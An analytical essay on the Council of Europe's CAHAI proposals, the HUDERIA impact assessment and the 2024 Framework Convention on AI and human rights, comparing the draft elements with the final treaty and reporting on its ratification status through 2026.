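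The treaty would aim to ensure that people develop, design and use AI in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It would set minimum standards and no detailed technical requirements. CAHAI also wanted a treaty that countries outside Europe could join. In 2020 the committee had avoided defining AI, but it now listed "artificial intelligence system" among six terms that the treaty should define. Nearly half of the consultation's respondents had favoured a simple, technologically neutral definition, and only one in six had wanted none.

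#### Scope: defence, security and private companies

National defence is outside the scope because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes it. The statute does not exclude national security in the same way, and CAHAI left that field, together with dual use, for further consideration. This was a large gap, because the police and intelligence services may use the same surveillance software, and respondents had ranked national security among the riskier fields.

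The committee wanted the treaty's basic principles to apply to both public and private bodies, with extra rules for law enforcement, courts and public administration. A company acting on behalf of a public authority would have to meet the public-sector standards, so an agency could not avoid them by outsourcing the work.

#### Risk classes and bans

CAHAI proposed sorting AI systems into risk categories such as low, high and unacceptable. Some basic requirements, including transparency, would apply to every system, because without them nobody could tell which category a system belonged to. Stricter requirements would depend on the level of risk.

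CAHAI recommended that the treaty provide for the "possibility" of a full or partial ban or moratorium where risks were unacceptable. It highlighted biometric systems that identify or categorise people or infer their emotions, particularly where this leads to mass surveillance, and social scoring that determines access to essential services, but did not recommend banning either outright. A government would first need objective evidence of an unacceptable risk and would have to show that no other feasible measure worked equally well. It should also be able to lift the ban if the risk fell. These conditions are demanding, and "legitimate exceptions" could weaken a ban further. The proposal fell well short of the ban on facial recognition in public spaces that 53 per cent of respondents wanted.

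#### Principles, safeguards and remedies

The principles largely follow the nine in the feasibility study. CAHAI added that the treaty should tailor rights to AI only where careful examination shows that existing standards do not protect people sufficiently. This condition addresses the complaint by the Netherlands and Sweden that the study had mixed up old and new rights. CAHAI favoured combining direct rights for individuals with obligations for states.

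Where an AI system makes or informs a decision affecting someone's legal rights or other significant interests, that person should at least have:

- an effective remedy before a national authority, such as a court;
- information that AI played a part in the decision;
- the choice of dealing with a human in addition to the system or instead of it;
- the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system.

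States could limit these rights by law where this is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. CAHAI also recommended protecting whistleblowers.

The list does not include a right to a meaningful explanation, although the feasibility study had proposed one and 88 per cent of respondents supported it. CAHAI called explainability one of the most important principles, but a general principle is less useful to a defendant than a right to demand an explanation. Public authorities would have to provide meaningful information about the role of AI in a decision, and people would have a right to human review, but both could give way to "competing legitimate overriding grounds". This falls short of what respondents wanted for courts, where nearly all of them thought a human judge should always review the result.

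#### Supervision and what was left to other texts

Each state would have to take measures to ensure compliance. CAHAI said only that provisions on independent national supervisors with enough money and staff "should be considered". A committee of the parties would support implementation internationally. CAHAI recommended only further study of civil liability, though 60 per cent of respondents had wanted a specific liability regime.

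CAHAI left health care, education, social benefits, deepfakes and the micro-targeting of voters to possible sectoral instruments, binding or not. The contested public-sector chapter contains the most practical suggestions for such texts. CAHAI suggested that a public body should ask whether AI suits the problem before it designs or buys a system, document its choices, and have the system audited independently where appropriate. It also suggested public registers listing each government system's purpose, developer and performance.

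### The impact assessment and HUDERIA

CAHAI called its proposed assessment HUDERIA, short for "Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment". The Legal Frameworks Group said the duty to assess a system belonged in the binding instrument, but the HUDERIA model for doing so could remain non-binding. That partly matches the consultation, where 79 per cent wanted impact assessments in a binding instrument.

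Every system would first undergo a short review, and only those with clear and objective signs of risk would need the full assessment. A program that formats court documents would probably stop there. One that estimates whether a suspect will reoffend would go through four steps:

1. **Risk identification.** The assessors list the rights and principles at stake. Here these would include liberty, a fair trial, equal treatment and the independence of the judge.
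2. **Impact assessment.** They estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, looking at factors such as data quality, explainability, human control, scale and whether the harm is reversible. Nobody can give a suspect back the months spent in custody because of a wrong score.
3. **Governance assessment.** They work out who is responsible for preventing harm and what role the affected people have. The court, the developer and the judge would all have duties, and the defence would need a way to object.
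4. **Mitigation and evaluation.** They choose countermeasures, such as testing error rates for different groups, and keep checking whether these work. If they do not work well enough, the authorities may have to prohibit the use.

The assessors would repeat the process after a substantial change or if the court wanted to use the program for something else, such as parole. The more severe or widespread the impact, the more they would have to involve people outside the project, especially those the program could harm.

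HUDERIA does not weigh benefits against harms, so faster trials would not cancel out a risk to the suspect's liberty. The authorities could consider later whether a legitimate interest justified the interference. Leaving out benefits at first keeps an agency from using efficiency to hide a problem, but it also leaves the feasibility study's comparison with not using AI to the later stage, when a court would have to make it.

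Assessing effects on democracy is harder because international law defines it less precisely than individual rights. CAHAI therefore used rights as indicators, so a system that hampers freedom of assembly also counts as harmful to democracy. A more practical weakness is that the committee did not specify who should carry out the assessment. Valcke and Villa had referred to independent assessments in June, but the chapter does not require independence. An agency assessing a program it wants to use would have an obvious reason to judge the risks leniently.

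CAI adopted a more developed HUDERIA methodology in November 2024, six months after the ministers adopted the treaty. It has four parts: a context-based risk analysis, a process for involving stakeholders, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a mitigation plan. The risk analysis serves much the same purpose as CAHAI's initial review. Stakeholder involvement, which CAHAI had required only "where relevant", became a separate part of the method, while governance no longer had its own step. The methodology is guidance, and states may adapt it or use another method. The Council of Europe now has a HUDERIA Academy, with branches for health and local authorities.

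## Strojin's public case for a binding treaty and what the 2024 convention adopted

Strojin presented the argument for a treaty at a conference in Bled on 28 June 2021, when CAHAI was about halfway between its feasibility study and its final report. He titled the talk "AI Regulation: Emerging binding legal instruments". In his slides, Strojin made five claims:

1. There is no legal vacuum around AI, but existing law has substantive and procedural gaps and protects people unevenly.
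2. Soft law has major limitations.
3. One horizontal treaty should set out common principles, with further instruments for particular sectors.
4. The treaty should not be overly prescriptive, so that it lasts and leaves room for useful innovation.
5. Common international norms would create trust in AI products across borders, so that their benefits could spread.

All five restate the feasibility study. Strojin condensed the first two, giving the chapter numbers, and copied the other three, including the words "this feasibility study". The slides therefore show what he was willing to defend in public as chair, which may differ from what he would have written himself. One slide also lists five older Council of Europe treaties, including those on cybercrime, biomedicine and, from 1964, standards for medicines. Strojin added no comment, but the list suggests that the organisation had regulated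 technology by treaty before.

The Council of Europe's leadership was already considering going beyond soft law when Strojin became chair. At CAHAI's first meeting in 2019, the deputy secretary general told members it was time to "look beyond charters", according to the Council of Europe's *Opening of the 1st meeting of the Ad Hoc Committee*.

Strojin's recorded remarks in the committee are cautious. According to the Council of Europe's minutes, he told the Policy Development Group in January 2021 that CAHAI would prepare elements for both binding and non-binding instruments, and that the group should work out which topics suited non-binding ones. When he reported in June that foreign ministers were working towards a treaty, he included their caveat that they were "keeping an open mind". Both passages are the secretariat's paraphrases, and neither shows him arguing with anyone who opposed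 a treaty.

The best evidence of his own view is an article he wrote two years later for a magazine for literary translators. Strojin (2023), in *Copyright in light of generative AI*, repeated that there is no legal vacuum but that "procedural and substantive gaps in current legal frameworks" limit existing rights. He then applied the idea to authors. EU copyright law allows developers to mine texts for training data unless the copyright holder opts out, so a translator has a right to refuse but hardly any way to enforce it. The mining is mostly invisible, nobody has to tell the translator about it, and there is no obvious legal basis for making the developer prove that it did not use the work.

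The article also contains a better argument for flexible rules than the slides do. Strojin compared three positions on the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal mentioned copyright only in passing. In November 2022, member states' governments wanted lighter obligations for "general AI". By June 2023, the public had tried generative AI, and the European Parliament wanted developers to disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. Strojin concluded that legislators struggle to foresee the effects of fast-moving technology and need an adaptable legal framework. He was less confident that they would get the content right. He wrote that future law can depend on lobbying as easily as on principles, and that authors are fragmented and at best on the defensive.

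His claims about gaps and flexibility are hard to reconcile. CAHAI had complained that existing rights were too general to help people such as a defendant who wants to examine a program. A treaty of broad principles is also general, so it closes such a gap only if states follow it with detailed law. The translator would need a law that specifically requires disclosure of training data, and an authority to enforce it.

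### The fear that rules would hold back innovation

Governments were often divided internally. Justice ministries leaned towards common rules, but some economic ministries were at first afraid of hampering innovation "in the race with the US and China", as Jan Kleijssen of the Council of Europe recalled in Tech For Good's *Human Rights In The Age Of AI*. The article argues in response that medicine and finance have flourished in Europe under tight regulation, and that the medical sector still developed one of the main Covid-19 vaccines in record time. It reports that CAHAI's members eventually accepted this.

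The reply shows that innovation can happen under strict rules, but not that the rules prevented none, because nobody knows which drugs or companies would have existed without them. The vaccine is also an unusual example, because governments ordered doses in advance and regulators reviewed trial data as it came in. Strojin's slides contain another answer from the study, which is that common rules give companies legal certainty and help them sell abroad. This could persuade an exporter if enough countries ratify the treaty and apply it in similar ways.

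Kleijssen also argued that ethics codes were no substitute for law because nobody can invoke one in court. His example was the Dutch benefits scandal. The tax authority's fraud-detection system singled out more than 20,000 families and discriminated against people with non-Dutch names. As many as 10,000 families had to repay tens of thousands of euros at short notice.

This only partly supports the case for a treaty. Data protection and equality law already bound the Dutch tax authority, and the courts rejected families' claims because judges assumed that an automated system could not make mistakes, according to the article. A treaty could have added duties to test the system and keep people in charge of it, but the families would still have needed judges willing to doubt the system.

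### The negotiations, 2022 to 2024

The Committee of Ministers set up CAI in 2022 and gave it the power to negotiate a treaty, which CAHAI had lacked. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador who had belonged to CAHAI's Policy Development Group, chaired the negotiations, with Strojin as vice-chair. Louise Riondel, CAI's co-secretary, describes the process in the conference proceedings edited by Sancin and colleagues. The 46 member states and the EU negotiated alongside eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and Argentina. Sixty-eight observers from civil society, academia and industry also took part. CAI held ten plenaries, as well as formal and informal drafting sessions.

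The negotiators worked fast. Governments had allowed less than two years for the talks, according to Kleijssen, and the member states' leaders made finishing the treaty a priority at their 2023 summit in Reykjavík. Global Partners Digital's *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024) describes the pace as "breakneck". Jasper Finke, who helped negotiate the text, later spoke of considerable time pressure, according to Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025).

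The negotiators unanimously agreed on a draft on 14 March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted it in Strasbourg on 17 May, and the treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

### The elements report and the treaty compared

CAI was free to depart from the elements report. It kept most of CAHAI's principles and its general plan for a treaty open to countries outside Europe, but changed much of what CAHAI had proposed on companies, bans and individual rights.

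#### Private companies

CAHAI had wanted the same basic principles to apply to public bodies and companies. Under the treaty, they apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 requires each state only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. The state must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

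This is the biggest retreat from the elements report. The United States had favoured a treaty limited to public bodies, and the choice of measures made it easier for a country with that position to sign. Stoyanova emphasises the Council of Europe setting, which probably mattered too, because human rights treaties mainly bind governments and states differ over how far they must control what companies do.

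Tech Policy Press' *Time for an International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft, called for "no ambiguity" about the parties' obligations, but the clause on companies is deliberately ambiguous. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activities to limit the treaty's effectiveness. "Exemption" is slightly too strong, since no party may ignore the risks that companies create, but a state that chooses its own measures also largely decides whether they are good enough.

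The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three declarations on companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies. The EU will do so by implementing its AI Act, which suggests that the treaty adds few new duties for companies in the EU market. Ukraine will take unspecified "other appropriate measures".

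#### National security and defence

The treaty excludes defence, as CAHAI had expected. CAHAI had left open whether the treaty should cover national security, and CAI decided this largely in favour of governments. Parties do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

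For the 46 member states, that includes the European Convention on Human Rights, which people can enforce through the Strasbourg court. The condition is weaker for the United States or Japan, which are outside that court's jurisdiction.

CAI wrote no separate rule for the dual-use systems that had divided CAHAI, so whether the treaty covers them depends on the purpose of the activity. The treaty covers face recognition software when the police use it to find a burglar, but perhaps not when an intelligence service uses the same software to find a spy. Since governments usually decide for themselves what national security requires, outsiders will find it difficult to check whether the exemption is applied properly.

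#### Research

CAHAI wanted the treaty to cover the development of AI as well as its use. CAI excluded research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A university team that builds a program to predict reoffending would normally be outside the treaty while it works in the lab. If a court tested the program on real suspects, the treaty would apply. This is a reasonable place to draw the line, because a wrong score could then, for the first time, lead to someone losing their freedom. But it also means outsiders may first examine a system after its developers have settled its design. Riondel describes the treaty as meant to be "conducive to technological progress and innovation", which would explain why negotiators wanted to protect early research.

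#### Bans

CAHAI had singled out some biometric systems and social scoring as candidates for a ban. The treaty names neither, but Article 16 requires each state to assess whether it needs a ban, a moratorium or some other measure for uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

This requires each state to consider a ban, but the state itself judges whether the incompatibility exists. CAI also dropped CAHAI's demanding conditions for bans. Governments are therefore freer than under CAHAI's proposal to impose bans or to impose none.

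#### Remedies and safeguards

The convention kept the right to an effective remedy, but states must provide remedies only to the extent that their international obligations already require them, and in a way consistent with their domestic legal systems. People must also be able to complain to a competent authority.

The convention left out the right CAHAI had proposed to choose a human instead of a machine. States must provide "effective procedural guarantees" when an AI system significantly affects human rights, but the article that requires this does not mention human review. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights had asked for it to be included during the final negotiations. The treaty's explanatory report gives review by a person as an example of a safeguard, but the report is not binding. States need only "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with an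 AI system, where this suits the context.

The treaty is more useful to a defendant than the elements report in one respect. CAHAI had listed only a right to know that AI had played a part in a decision. Article 14 requires states to take measures to ensure that affected people have enough information to contest a decision that a system made or substantially informed. Telling a defendant only that the judge used a program would hardly be enough for that. But states have to give affected people the information only "where appropriate and applicable", and a company could argue that disclosing its method is inappropriate.

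#### Risk assessment and oversight

The duty to assess risks that CAHAI proposed is now Article 16 of the convention. States must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life, document the results and, where appropriate, require testing before first use. CAI left out CAHAI's risk categories and instead required that measures be "graduated and differentiated" according to the circumstances. Use of HUDERIA remains voluntary.

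The treaty went further on national oversight than CAHAI, which had only suggested considering independent supervisors. It requires every party to have at least one oversight mechanism that works independently and impartially and has the necessary powers, expertise and resources.

International oversight is weaker. According to the Council of Europe, a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, will determine how far states are implementing the treaty. Each state must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that, so governments will mainly be judging one another. The conference can make recommendations, but it cannot fine a state or hear a complaint from an individual.

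### Strojin's 2024 judgment and the defence of the treaty

Strojin gave his own explanation of the changes in an abstract for the June 2024 conference in Ljubljana, written in March as negotiators were finishing both the treaty and the EU's AI Act. He wrote that both began with horizontal, risk-based, proportionate and technology-neutral approaches, but were influenced during the negotiations by "technology, commercialization, constitutional and political organization, and various strategic interests".

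He did not match these factors to particular clauses or call the result worse. One could attribute the clause on companies to commercial interests and different constitutions, and the security exemption to strategic interests, but that is an interpretation. The abstract fits his 2023 remark that lobbying can decide the direction of a law. He also treated the future effectiveness of both instruments as a question worth examining, which is rather cautious for the vice-chair of the committee that had just completed one of them.

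Riondel argued for the treaty in the same proceedings. She said that its provisions are general so that they can outlast today's technology, and that they supplement existing human rights law. She also saw geopolitical value in an agreement between democratic governments from several parts of the world. The Council of Europe's earlier conventions on data protection and cybercrime had become global benchmarks, and she thought this one could too.

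Other assessments support parts of this. Hoxtell doubts the treaty's effectiveness but thinks its flexible, technology-neutral principles make it more robust. Global Partners Digital called the agreed draft a milestone and a potential global standard. At a panel Schneider moderated, speakers from different countries stressed the importance of international cooperation, according to Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights*.

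The cybercrime comparison also raises doubt about whether such flexibility was needed. The Budapest Convention attracted more than 60 parties even though it obliges them to make specific acts criminal, so a treaty can be fairly precise and still popular. But governments generally want help in catching criminals, and they have less reason to welcome limits on their own use of AI or on companies they hope will compete with foreign rivals. The United States may well have taken part only because the treaty was flexible. Whether that justified the flexibility depends partly on whether the United States ever ratifies.

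### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

Ten parties signed in Vilnius on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU, according to Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, Switzerland in March and Uruguay in September. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

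On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database still listed 21 signatories. Fifteen were Council of Europe member states outside the EU, a group in which only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey had not signed. Five were countries outside the Council of Europe. The other was the EU itself, and none of its 27 members, including Slovenia, was listed separately.

Only the EU had ratified the convention. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then deposited its ratification on 15 May 2026, at a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău.

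The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three. Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the treaty then takes effect on the first day of the following month. It had one ratification in late October 2026, so the earliest it could enter into force was 1 February 2027.
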